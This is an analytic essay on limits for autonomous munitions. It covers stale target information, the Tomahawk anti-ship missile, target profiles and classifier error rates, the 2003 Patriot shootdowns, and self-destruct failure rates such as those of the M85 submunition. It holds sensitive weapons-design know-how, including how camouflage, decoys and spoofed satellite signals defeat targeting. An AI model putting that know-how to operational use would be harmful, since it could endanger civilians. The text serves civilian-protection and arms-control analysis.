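Old information also makes a moving target harder to find. A ship that travels at 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles per hour, can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour. That is a circle of about 707 square nautical miles. Because the radius grows in proportion to time, the area grows with its square:

**area = π × (speed × time)²**

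| Age of the information | Chance that no civilian has entered (2 per hour) | Area in which a 30-knot ship may be (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 86% | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 79 |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 707 |
| 60 minutes | 14% | 2,827 |
| 150 minutes | 0.7% | 17,671 |

Knowing the ship's course reduces the area it could be in. If it has strayed no more than 30 degrees to either side of its last heading, that area after half an hour is one-sixth of the circle, or about 118 square nautical miles. But a captain who suspects an attack can turn by more than 30 degrees, and the ship may then be outside that area.

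A missile sent after the ship must search the larger area, where it may meet other ships. If neutral ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square nautical miles, the half-hour circle has about a 50 percent chance of containing none. After an hour, the chance falls to 6 percent.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which it introduced on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983 but never fired in combat. The TASM flew to the area where a Soviet ship was likely to be and looked for it there, whereas the better-known Tomahawks hit fixed targets on land. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, it flew a winding pattern, listened for enemy radar and used its own radar to lock on to a target. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, calls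 it the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

The Tomahawk could fly much farther than the launching ship's sensors could see. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing that draws on the historian Norman Friedman, describes how the Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into one picture of shipping, and estimated where each ship had gone since its last report. The time a sensor report took to reach the launching ship fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than one. Flying a search pattern used up fuel, which cut the missile's effective range from 450 nautical miles to about 250.

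At Mach 0.75, or roughly 500 knots near sea level, a direct flight of 250 nautical miles takes half an hour. In that time, a 30-knot target could move anywhere within a circle of 707 square nautical miles, even if the operator knew its exact position at launch. If the information is already an hour old at launch, the circle covers about 6,360 square nautical miles, nine times as much. A shorter time window cannot solve this, because the missile needs the half hour to arrive.

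Officers had doubts about the TASM at the time. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, since nobody could see the target or tell whether friendly or neutral ships were close to it. Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ones. The Navy had wanted 90 percent to hit the intended ship. The TASM did better if it is judged as an autonomous munition with the target class "enemy ship", since 70 of its 78 hits were on permitted targets and the other eight, about one in ten, were false attacks. Naval Gazing doesn't give the age of the data or the density of shipping in the simulation, so it's unclear how many of the misses and false attacks came from old information.

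The Navy retired the missile in 1994. Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer who trained on it, told Scharre that crews were not confident about how the situation would change between firing and arrival. The missile could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant vessel, so commanders were unlikely to get approval to fire it except in all-out war with the Soviet Union. They also didn't want to waste an expensive weapon on a search area that might be empty. McGrath is one officer remembering events decades later, but a 2016 history from the U.S. Naval Institute gives similar reasons, saying that the fleet could not identify ships well enough at several hundred miles and that a fast ship could move far during the flight. Naval Gazing also cites the end of the Cold War, after which the Navy converted the missiles for use against land targets. The explanations are consistent, because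 the one war in which commanders might have accepted the risk became much less likely when the Cold War ended.

When Scharre asked McGrath what a future missile most needed, McGrath chose a data link over autonomy. A link lets people send the missile newer information about the target during the flight, so it doesn't have to rely only on what they knew at launch.

### When contact is lost before the window ends

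An operator may set a two-hour window for a supervised munition because fresh video keeps arriving and the operator can call off an attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, such supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. If jamming cuts the link after 20 minutes, the operator can no longer intervene and probably can't see the area either, but 100 minutes remain in a window that was chosen on the assumption of supervision.

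One remedy is to give the munition a shorter window that restarts with every contact. If the operator accepts information up to ten minutes old, the software lets the munition attack for ten minutes after the last confirmed contact and then blocks attacks until the link returns. The window should restart only after a person has looked at the area again, because an automatic signal that the radio works doesn't show whether civilians are present.

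The objection is that an enemy can then stop every munition by jamming for ten minutes. A munition that continues until its original window closes stays useful, but nobody can recall it. If a ceasefire begins 12 minutes into a 40-minute window, a munition without a link may attack for another 28 minutes. The window's length is the only limit on that delay that doesn't depend on the radio.

A compromise is to change which targets are allowed after contact is lost. *Army of None* raises the question of whether armed drones under jamming should go home, strike fixed targets that people had already approved, or also attack new targets they find. Approval of a fixed target, such as a bunker, stays valid longer than permission to attack whatever turns up, so the case for continuing against the bunker is stronger. However, civilians can still walk up to the bunker, and the operator's knowledge of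 whether any are nearby goes out of date just as quickly.

Markoff (2014), in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, reports that in a 2013 test off California, an experimental anti-ship missile lost contact halfway to its destination, then chose which of three ships to attack and hit an unmanned freighter. Scharre disputes this kind of description. In the manufacturer's video, people choose a particular ship before launch, and the missile uses its sensors only to find that ship again among others. On Scharre's account, people still choose the target, but they can't change their minds after contact is lost.

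### Windows that are too short or too long

A window can also be so short that most munitions expire before finding a target. Suppose enemy radars in an area switch on at random, once per hour on average, and a munition overhead always finds and attacks the first one to switch on. The operator launches a new munition whenever the previous one expires, until one attacks.

| Time window | Chance that one munition attacks | Average launches per attack | Average expired munitions per attack |
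|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 minutes | 63% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 150 minutes | 92% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With ten-minute windows, the operator uses about six times as many munitions as with windows of two and a half hours. Each expired munition may also become a dud. In every row, armed munitions search for an average total of one hour per attack, because a radar is equally likely to switch on in the next minute whichever munition is overhead.

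Shorter windows reduce the danger to civilians only if the operator checks the area again before each launch. An operator who launches six munitions one after another based on a single photograph, each with a ten-minute window, in effect sets a one-hour window. An operator who checks again and finds people in the area can delay the next launch, whereas a munition with a longer window would still be searching.

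The cost of wasted weapons gives operators a reason to set longer windows, especially when a missile costs a million dollars or more. Drones that can return with their weapons unused weaken that reason, as *Army of None* notes, because a window that closes without an attack costs little more than the fuel. This also makes it cheaper to send drones out when nobody knows whether there is a target.

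## The target class: restricting what the munition may attack

Inside its permitted area and time window, a munition may pass over delivery vans, tractors and friendly vehicles before it reaches an enemy tank. The operator can't point out one tank in advance, so designers give the munition a description of tanks based on features its sensors can measure. In practice that description is the target class, and it rarely covers exactly the objects the operator has in mind.

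### From a kind of object to a pattern of sensor data

A munition that attacks radars carries a library of radar signals. Each entry lists features such as the frequency, the length of the pulses and the time between them, and the software compares incoming signals with the entries. Torpedoes and naval mines can use the sound of a ship's machinery, and some mines also sense how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Some anti-tank weapons search for a hot object of roughly a tank's size and shape. A trained image classifier uses features that a program derived from many labeled pictures, rather than features a person wrote down.

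A target profile is the set of conditions, including sensor readings, under which a weapon applies force. Richard Moyes uses the term in his paper for Article 36, and his simplest example is the landmine. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms, and a typical anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150 kilograms. Armies lay anti-personnel mines against enemy soldiers, but children, cows and cars also fit the profile.

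A weapon attacks whatever matches its profile. Moyes draws the intended targets and the matching objects as two circles that only partly overlap. Intended targets outside the profile escape, and attacks on matching objects that nobody intended to hit are false attacks. A profile based on the sound of one particular warship will match few other objects, but the weapon is useless against any other ship and may miss even that one if a damaged propeller changes its sound. A profile for hot vehicle engines covers nearly every moving tank, but it also covers buses. Broad wording can also cause false attacks, even when the sensors work perfectly. "Any armored vehicle", an example from Just Security, includes armored ambulances and the operator's own tanks.

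Moyes argues that commanders must know everything that can trigger a weapon, including things they don't want to hit. Testing an engine-heat profile only on armored vehicles doesn't show that the weapon will attack only armored vehicles. Machine learning makes this harder to know, because the objects that fool a classifier may not look like the target to a person. In an outline for regulation, Moyes (2019) calls for a ban on weapons that are too complex to control. He says these could include weapons with machine-learned target profiles, if commanders don't know what actually triggers them.

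A profile's transparency is little evidence of its accuracy. Anyone can understand a 10-kilogram threshold, but it doesn't exclude children. A classifier that nobody can explain may have a low error rate in tests. However, that rate holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and a commander who doesn't know what the classifier responds to can't easily judge whether a new place is similar enough.

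### Why recognition errors pass through the limit

The fire gate can check the area and the time without the recognition software, but for the target class it can only check whether that software's label is on the permitted list. If the software labels a bus as a tank and tanks are on the list, the bus passes the check.

The class limit protects objects that the software recognizes correctly, such as a bus labeled "bus". This is an improvement over a weapon that attacks any vehicle. But locking the list of permitted targets or verifying the gate's code more thoroughly does not protect a bus that the software mislabels as one of those targets.

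Designers can partly get around this by measuring some property of the target with a separate instrument. An anti-submarine torpedo homes in on sound, and surface ships also make noise. A depth limit keeps the torpedo from rising above a chosen level, which protects those ships even if the sonar software mislabels them as submarines. The torpedo gets its depth from the water pressure, which increases by about one atmosphere every ten meters. If the limit is 40 meters and the deepest hull in the area reaches down 15, the torpedo stays at least 25 meters below every ship. The limit also protects any submarine at the surface, and it can't distinguish an enemy submarine from a friendly or neutral one.

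On land there are fewer such opportunities, because tanks and buses use the same roads. A gate could reject an object labeled as a tank if it is three meters long or moving at 120 kilometers per hour, though many trucks would pass both tests. The measurement also has to be independent of the picture used to label the object, because one bad picture can spoil both the label and a length estimated from it.

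Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested an independent check of this kind for defending a port against explosive drone boats disguised as ordinary craft. A camera assigns each boat a class, and separate software checks whether a boat of that class would normally move that way as it approaches. The attacker can change the boat's appearance but can't easily falsify the radar measurement of its motion. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats the camera had labeled recreational, a check on how fast the boat was closing on the port flagged 94 to 95 percent, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 percent. Reifschneider used recorded transponder tracks in place of radar data, so the check might do worse with a real radar.

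In the same study, flagging every boat that failed either check also flagged 12.3 percent of harmless recreational boats. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for sending a patrol boat to look, but it would be disastrous for deciding to fire. In a fire gate, a physical check should be one more condition that must hold before an attack, so that its errors can only prevent attacks.

### Five tanks among 200 civilian vehicles

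Suppose a permitted area contains 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the munition's software examines each of them once. It recognizes 90 percent of tanks and mislabels 2 percent of civilian vehicles as tanks. On average, it correctly detects 4.5 tanks (5 × 0.9) and falsely detects 4 (200 × 0.02). Of the 8.5 objects with the label "tank", 47 percent are civilian vehicles, even though the software is right about 98 percent of the civilian vehicles it examines. In general:

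**share of detections that are wrong = false detections ÷ (false detections + correct detections)**

With the same software and the same five tanks, the share depends on the traffic:

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Correct detections | False detections | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 200 | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 20 | 82% |

Therefore, if a manufacturer quotes only the 90 and 2 percent, the operator cannot work out how often a detection will be right without knowing how many vehicles of each kind are in the area. If the five tanks leave before the munition arrives, every detection will be false.

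Recognizing tanks more reliably would hardly reduce the share of false detections, which would be 44 percent even if the software recognized all five tanks. To cut that share to 5 percent while still recognizing 90 percent of tanks, the software would have to mistake no more than about one in 850 civilian vehicles for a tank.

Designers can reduce false detections by requiring more confidence before the software applies the label "tank", but the software then misses some real tanks. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the mislabeling rate to 0.5 percent and the recognition rate to 60 percent. The software then labels one civilian vehicle and three of the five tanks as tanks, so a quarter of its detections are wrong. A stricter setting helps only if the software is usually less confident when it is wrong.

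The 2 percent is an average, and the errors may not be random. For example, four of the 200 vehicles might be tracked excavators that the software always labels as tanks. A second look from the same direction would then repeat the error, and a town with a large construction site would be in much more danger than the average suggests. The number of false attacks also depends on how many munitions search and for how long.

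### Recognition tests under changed conditions

The example keeps the error rates fixed, but real ones change with the viewing angle, the camera and the enemy's efforts to hide. This happens with synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground through cloud and darkness. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that neural networks score about 99 percent on the standard public test, which uses radar images of ten military vehicles. They often do worse on images taken under other conditions. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so the same vehicle produces a different pattern.

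*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* also tested software trained on images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. The software mostly labelled images of those few as types it had been trained on from that angle. This is worrying in a weapon, because if a munition's library has many overhead images of tanks and none of the local farm machinery, the software may label a harvester as whichever tank it most resembles.

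Radio signals can cause the same problem. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes a detector that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. It averaged 99.2 percent accuracy on the two situations in its training data, a linked drone and ordinary background signals. When the researchers switched on a controller with no drone connected, the detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans. The 99.2 percent figure did not reflect this error because the first test did not include a controller on its own.

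Camouflage deliberately changes how a vehicle looks, and it can make a detector much less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its score for finding vehicles and naming their type, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The camouflage test included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, and in a war between the United States and Russia, confusing the two could mean attacking one's own side. Adding training pictures with camouflage drawn by an image generator raised the score to 69.9. Adding pictures with plain black bars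 across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles.

Smaller and more distant targets are harder still. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 percent on a similar accuracy measure. The result is weak evidence about purpose-built weapons, since the detectors had no military training data and lost some points for drawing a box around a tank without its barrel. In one way, though, the test was easier than a munition's task, because it merged tanks, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", so a detector could score well without telling a tank from a van.

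In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested detectors that look for drones in heat images. The detector that found the most drones still missed 42 percent of them, and 37 percent of its detections were false. A larger version with the same training data cut the false share to 3 percent but missed 54 percent of the drones, the same trade-off as in the tank example. Detectors trained on other collections of images had false shares of up to 76 percent on the same test. The false detections included crewed aircraft, a serious error for a munition that intercepts drones.

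None of these studies tested a weapon in service, and armed forces probably have better training data than universities and research institutes can publish. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about any single accuracy figure, especially since an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. Camouflage can stop a tank from matching the profile, while a heated inflatable decoy may match it as well as a real tank does. Decoys mainly waste munitions, but if the enemy places one beside an occupied house, a munition that attacks it may kill the people inside.

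### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defense system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles. The Patriot isn't an autonomous munition, and people took part in both mistaken engagements, but its software did classify objects by fixed criteria.

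Early on March 23, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that, like the HARM, homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, killing both men on the aircraft. According to the British inquiry, summarized in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on many kinds from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and fitted to the known Iraqi threat.

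Another criterion was the lack of a reply from a transponder, a device that identifies a friendly aircraft when a radio signal queries it. Missiles don't carry transponders, so the lack of a reply is some evidence of a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder may not reply either. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the crew couldn't see. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The missing reply helped to justify the attack, although a cautious fire gate would block an attack when a value is missing.

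*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more weight on the transponder, blaming its failure for the misidentification, and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. This is compatible with the inquiry's account, since the inquiry also thought that a working transponder would have prevented the attack. But transponder failures were foreseeable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. Classification criteria are badly designed for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft if they are safe only when every friendly transponder works.

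On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala in central Iraq. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, the air-defense command center also designated it as one, and a second battery then made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary released to the press didn't explain how anyone took the jet for a missile, so the case against the classification criteria is weaker here than for the Tornado. The agreement between the batteries was still poor confirmation, because two Patriot batteries are likely to share the same faults, much more so than a camera and a pressure gauge.

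The numbers resemble the tank example. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of the 11 targets, or 18 percent, were false, although this was only one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and recommended more operator control. More control can help only if operators have other information to compare with the computer's label. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol on its screen, had been trained to trust the system, and lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

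### Military objects and people

Many proposals for rules on autonomous weapons would allow only military objects as target classes and exclude people. One reason is that sensors can identify military objects more reliably than combatants. A tank's shape, size and heat usually reveal what it is, and civilians rarely drive one. No sensor can measure whether a person is a combatant. Soldiers may wear civilian clothes, and farmers may carry rifles. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight may no longer lawfully be attacked, but looks much the same to a sensor. Moyes doubts that any marker of combatant status would be reliable where civilians may be present. Training data could also lead software to treat age, sex or ethnicity as a sign that someone is a combatant.

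The other reason is moral. In Moyes's view, a weapon that selects people by sensor data reduces them to data points, which is wrong even if every one of them is an enemy soldier. Artillery crews also kill soldiers they never see, but Moyes distinguishes the two cases because a person aiming artillery judges that the target is at a particular place at a particular time, whereas a munition with a target profile strikes wherever the sensor pattern appears. Readers who are unpersuaded can still accept the practical argument, at least for places with civilians. Moyes also considers allowing such weapons only where civilians have effectively been kept out, but regards that as a much weaker rule than a ban.

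Excluding people as a target class doesn't keep people from being killed. A munition that destroys a tank usually kills its crew and may kill bystanders. Some target classes are also hard to separate from people. For example, a munition that attacks motorcycles in effect attacks their riders. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban on autonomous targeting of people but warns that the ban would not be enough by itself.

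Participants in the international talks have also suggested giving weapons profiles of things to spare, so that a munition would hold its fire if it detected an ambulance near the target. As an extra condition in the fire gate, this could only prevent attacks. The law of war requires attackers to presume that objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but software can spare only what matches a stored pattern, so it would not protect an unmarked car carrying the wounded. Moyes objects that fighters might respond by painting red crosses on their trucks, and that commanders might launch into places they would otherwise have avoided. Moyes suggests that commanders should ignore such features when estimating harm to civilians, which would remove the incentive to launch more often.

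An attack can be unlawful even when the software labels the object correctly. The ICRC (2026) points out that with a general target profile, the user doesn't know in advance who or what the weapon will strike. Friendly troops may have just captured the next T-72 that matches the profile, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender.

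## Self-destruct and self-deactivation: how they work and how often they fail

If a munition runs out of fuel and falls into a field without exploding, a farmer may strike it with a plow years later. Self-destruct and self-deactivation both reduce this danger in very different ways.

### Active and passive mechanisms

Self-destruct is active, so it needs a trigger. This may be a timer, a navigation fix outside the permitted area, or the loss of the target, as in the HARM's pre-briefed mode. A signal then has to reach a detonator, and the detonator has to set off the main charge.

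American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, use a timer to self-destruct. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors on mines in the 1991 Gulf War, gives the Army's description of how they work. A mine must receive two signals at launch before it can arm. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic and also sets the self-destruct time. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, its circuits run a self-test. About 0.5 percent of mines fail the test and destroy themselves immediately. The others self-destruct after 80 to 100 percent of the set time, so a mine set for four hours may explode after three hours and 12 minutes, and no working mine should outlast its setting.

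Self-deactivation needs no trigger, because it happens when the battery runs down. If the battery dies early, a mine with an electric fuze may fail to self-destruct, but it also cannot fire at a passing truck. Self-deactivation therefore backs up self-destruct when the battery fails.

Self-deactivation by running down the battery is a slow backup. The battery has to last through the longest mission in the worst conditions, so in easy conditions it lasts much longer. The longest self-destruct setting on most American scatterable mines is 15 days, but their batteries may take up to 120 days to run down. A cold battery can stop delivering power and recover when the weather warms up, so a mine whose battery is too cold to work doesn't count as deactivated. The method works only if the fuze needs electricity, because a spring or a loose striker can set off a mechanical fuze decades later.

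A deactivated munition still contains its explosive, which a fire or a nearby explosion may set off. Clearance teams cannot tell from the outside whether the battery is flat, so they have to treat every munition as live. A successful self-destruct leaves little to clear, so designers usually make it the primary mechanism and self-deactivation the backup.

### Where a flying munition should end its flight

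A mine destroys itself where it lies, but a loitering munition can move first. It may be able to fly back and land, dive into a spot the operator chose because it appeared empty, or explode in the air.

Returning saves the munition and leaves nothing behind, but it brings a warhead back to the crew. The munition must either disarm itself reliably or not arm until it begins an attack. It must also keep enough fuel for the trip back. If the landing site is 15 kilometers away and the munition flies at 100 kilometers per hour, it has to stop searching at least nine minutes before its fuel runs out. A headwind of 30 kilometers per hour raises that to almost 13 minutes. Many munitions have no means of landing.

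Diving into a lake or quarry uses less fuel if the spot is close, and it keeps the warhead away from the crew. But the operator judged the spot to be empty before launch, and that may no longer be true. If the warhead doesn't explode on impact, the munition may also bury itself and be harder to find.

An explosion in the air destroys the warhead and keeps the enemy from capturing the electronics, but fragments and wreckage fall on whatever is below. If the wreckage endangers anyone within 10 meters of where it lands, the danger area is 314 square meters. With everyone outdoors, that area contains an average of 1.6 people in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometer, and 0.016 on farmland with 50 people per square kilometer. If the munition explodes on the ground and endangers everyone within 50 meters, the averages are 39 people in the town and 0.4 on the farmland. In this example, a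 ground explosion on farmland endangers fewer people than wreckage falling on the town.

It would therefore be dangerous to program a munition to detonate wherever it is when a limit lapses. If its time window closes while it is over a town, it should stop attacking immediately but fly on before destroying itself. Triggering self-destruction when a munition leaves its permitted area adds another risk, because false satellite signals could make it calculate that it is outside the area while it is above houses, and it would explode there.

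A designer could rank these exits so that the munition lands if it can reach the landing site, flies to the disposal spot if it can't, and detonates in the air only if it can reach neither. But a munition that has lost its position cannot find either place or determine what is underneath it. Self-deactivation doesn't require a known position, although the munition still has to come down somewhere.

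### Rules for torpedoes, mines and submunitions

The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines contains rules resembling all three triggers. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, which in effect means when they leave their permitted area. Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their mark. The torpedo rule is the most relevant to loitering munitions because it covers a weapon that has traveled toward a target and failed to hit it.

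The convention set no failure rate. Countries that did not yet have such mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a historical article on the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an international agreement on landmines, sets numerical limits on failures in anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver from a distance. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have self-deactivation as a backup, and with both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the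 same standard unless soldiers fence and guard the area.

The protocol is much weaker on anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance. It requires an effective self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no percentages. In the protocol, self-neutralization means only that a mechanism makes the mine inoperable.

The percentages apply to activated mines, so they exclude any mine that fails to arm because its fuze jammed. Someone who finds such a mine can't easily tell it from an activated one.

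A cluster munition is a container that releases many small explosive submunitions. The 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, printed in the UK Government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both electronic self-destruct and electronic self-deactivation.

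This test sets no maximum failure rate, so a government can check whether a weapon passes by examining its design. Limiting the number of submunitions also reduces the number of duds. If 10 percent fail, a weapon with nine submunitions leaves about one dud, while an American artillery rocket with 644 leaves about 64.

Neither treaty's standards cover an ordinary loitering munition. It isn't a mine, because nobody places it on or near the ground to wait for a person or vehicle, and it isn't a cluster munition, because it releases no submunitions. Self-neutralization has come up in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but the mine protocol remains the main source of numerical standards.

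### How reliable the backup must be

The protocol gives a failure rate for self-destruct and another for both mechanisms together. The rate for the backup follows from these two:

**share still working = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those that also fail to deactivate**

If 10 percent of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in up to 1 percent of those cases, for an overall failure rate of one in 1,000 (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Out of 10,000 activated mines, 1,000 would fail to self-destruct, and ten of those would still work after 120 days. The backup can be less reliable if the self-destruct mechanism is more reliable. For example, if only 2 percent of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in up to 5 percent of those cases.

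The backup's 1 percent failure rate has to hold among mines that have already failed to self-destruct. Testing the backup on ordinary mines gives the same figure only if the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose that, out of 10,000 mines, self-destruct fails in 1,000 and the backup fails in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten mines will have both, and the weapon just meets the standard. But if a shared cause makes all 100 backup failures occur among the 1,000 mines that failed to self-destruct, 100 mines will still be working, ten times the limit, even though each mechanism would have the same failure rate as before when tested separately.

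A single cause could make both self-destruct and self-deactivation fail. A faulty clock circuit could delay self-destruct and also keep the fuze from shutting down. A factory could install the wrong battery in a whole batch, or cold weather could slow both mechanisms. The protocol's figure of one in 1,000 applies to the two mechanisms combined. A manufacturer can't show that a mine meets it by multiplying two separately measured failure rates, because that assumes the failures are independent.

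As with flight termination systems, proving a low failure rate takes many trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, a test without any failures therefore shows only that:

**failure rate < about 3 ÷ number of trials**

Thirty trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, and 300 show that it is below about 1 percent. To confirm the protocol's figure of one in 1,000 directly, an army would have to leave about 3,000 mines in place for 120 days and then find none that still worked. Even then, the result would hold only for similar ground and weather.

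### M85 submunitions in Norway and Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli artillery submunition that weighs about 300 grams and explodes on impact. A typical shell scatters 49 of them. If the impact fuze fails, a slow-burning delay should set off the submunition 15 seconds after it arms, usually five to seven seconds after it lands. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reports that the manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, claims fewer than 1 percent become duds. Before the 2008 convention, several governments argued that submunitions with self-destruct should stay legal because so few would be left unexploded.

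*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared this claim with results from a Norwegian firing range and from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the weapon in 2006. Its publishers included Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organization that opposes cluster munitions, and the defense research institute of Norway, whose army owned a large stock of M85s.

In Norway in 2006, artillery crews fired 9,408 submunitions onto flat, hard gravel, and 104 of them, or 1.11 percent, became duds. Sensors recorded the time of each explosion, which let researchers identify 26 that came from the self-destruct delay. Nine of the duds had armed without exploding, so self-destruct failed in 9 of the 35 cases where it could have worked, or 26 percent. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be from about 12 to 43 percent.

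The other 95 duds had never fully armed. The M85 can't self-destruct until it has armed, so a submunition whose arming mechanism jams can't explode on impact or self-destruct. The impact fuze and the self-destruct device also share a detonator. As a result, self-destruct prevented far fewer duds than it would have if it had worked independently 74 percent of the time. The impact fuze failed to set off 130 submunitions (104 duds and 26 that self-destructed). An independent device with a 74 percent success rate would have destroyed about 96 of them and left 34 duds, or 0.36 percent of all the submunitions fired. The real device destroyed 26, which lowered the dud rate from 1.38 to 1.11 percent.

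In Lebanon, the researchers searched strike sites on and below the surface. They counted duds and worked out from empty shell casings and other parts how many shells had opened there. Three sites gave firm results:

| Place | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.9% |
| Norway, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.5% |
| Lebanon, near Aytarun, first site | 196 at most | 19 | at least 10% |
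| Lebanon, near Aytarun, second site | 147 | 17 | 12% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12% |

The Lebanese figures leave out shells that failed to open properly. At Bafliyah, three such shells left another 43 duds, and including them raises the site's dud rate to 25 percent. Although this rate is a worse measure of the submunition's reliability, it better reflects what a farmer would find there.

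The main weakness is how the sites were chosen. Clearance teams reported places where they found duds, so the sample would have missed any strike in which every submunition exploded. The average for all M85s in Lebanon may therefore be lower than 10 percent. But selection alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between these sites and the manufacturer's claim. If each submunition failed independently 1 percent of the time, only about one in 100,000 shells carrying 49 submunitions would leave six or more duds.

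In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and self-destruct had failed. If self-destruct worked 74 percent of the time there too, the impact fuzes must have failed on roughly one submunition in five after arming. Either the fuzes did much worse than on Norwegian gravel or self-destruct did worse than in the tests, and the counts aren't enough to tell which.

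The M85 also appears to have failed more often than expected in southern Iraq, where Britain fired more than 100,000 of them in 2003. British commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent, but a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 percent. One person's recollection is much weaker evidence than the searches in Lebanon.

Manufacturers and governments have replied in several ways. Switzerland says that technical changes make its version different from the one in Lebanon. King and colleagues answer that small changes would not affect most of the causes of failure they found, which included damage as the submunitions left the shell. Others quote a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which leaves out duds that haven't armed. To imitate rough handling, the Norwegian researchers put unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer for up to 30 minutes,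 and 19 percent exploded. An unarmed dud can therefore finish arming when someone carries it away.

The M85 left far fewer duds than older American submunitions without self-destruct, but it was also newer and better made, so self-destruct may explain only part of the difference. Self-destruct can also make clearance more dangerous, because a dud then has two mechanisms that might set it off.

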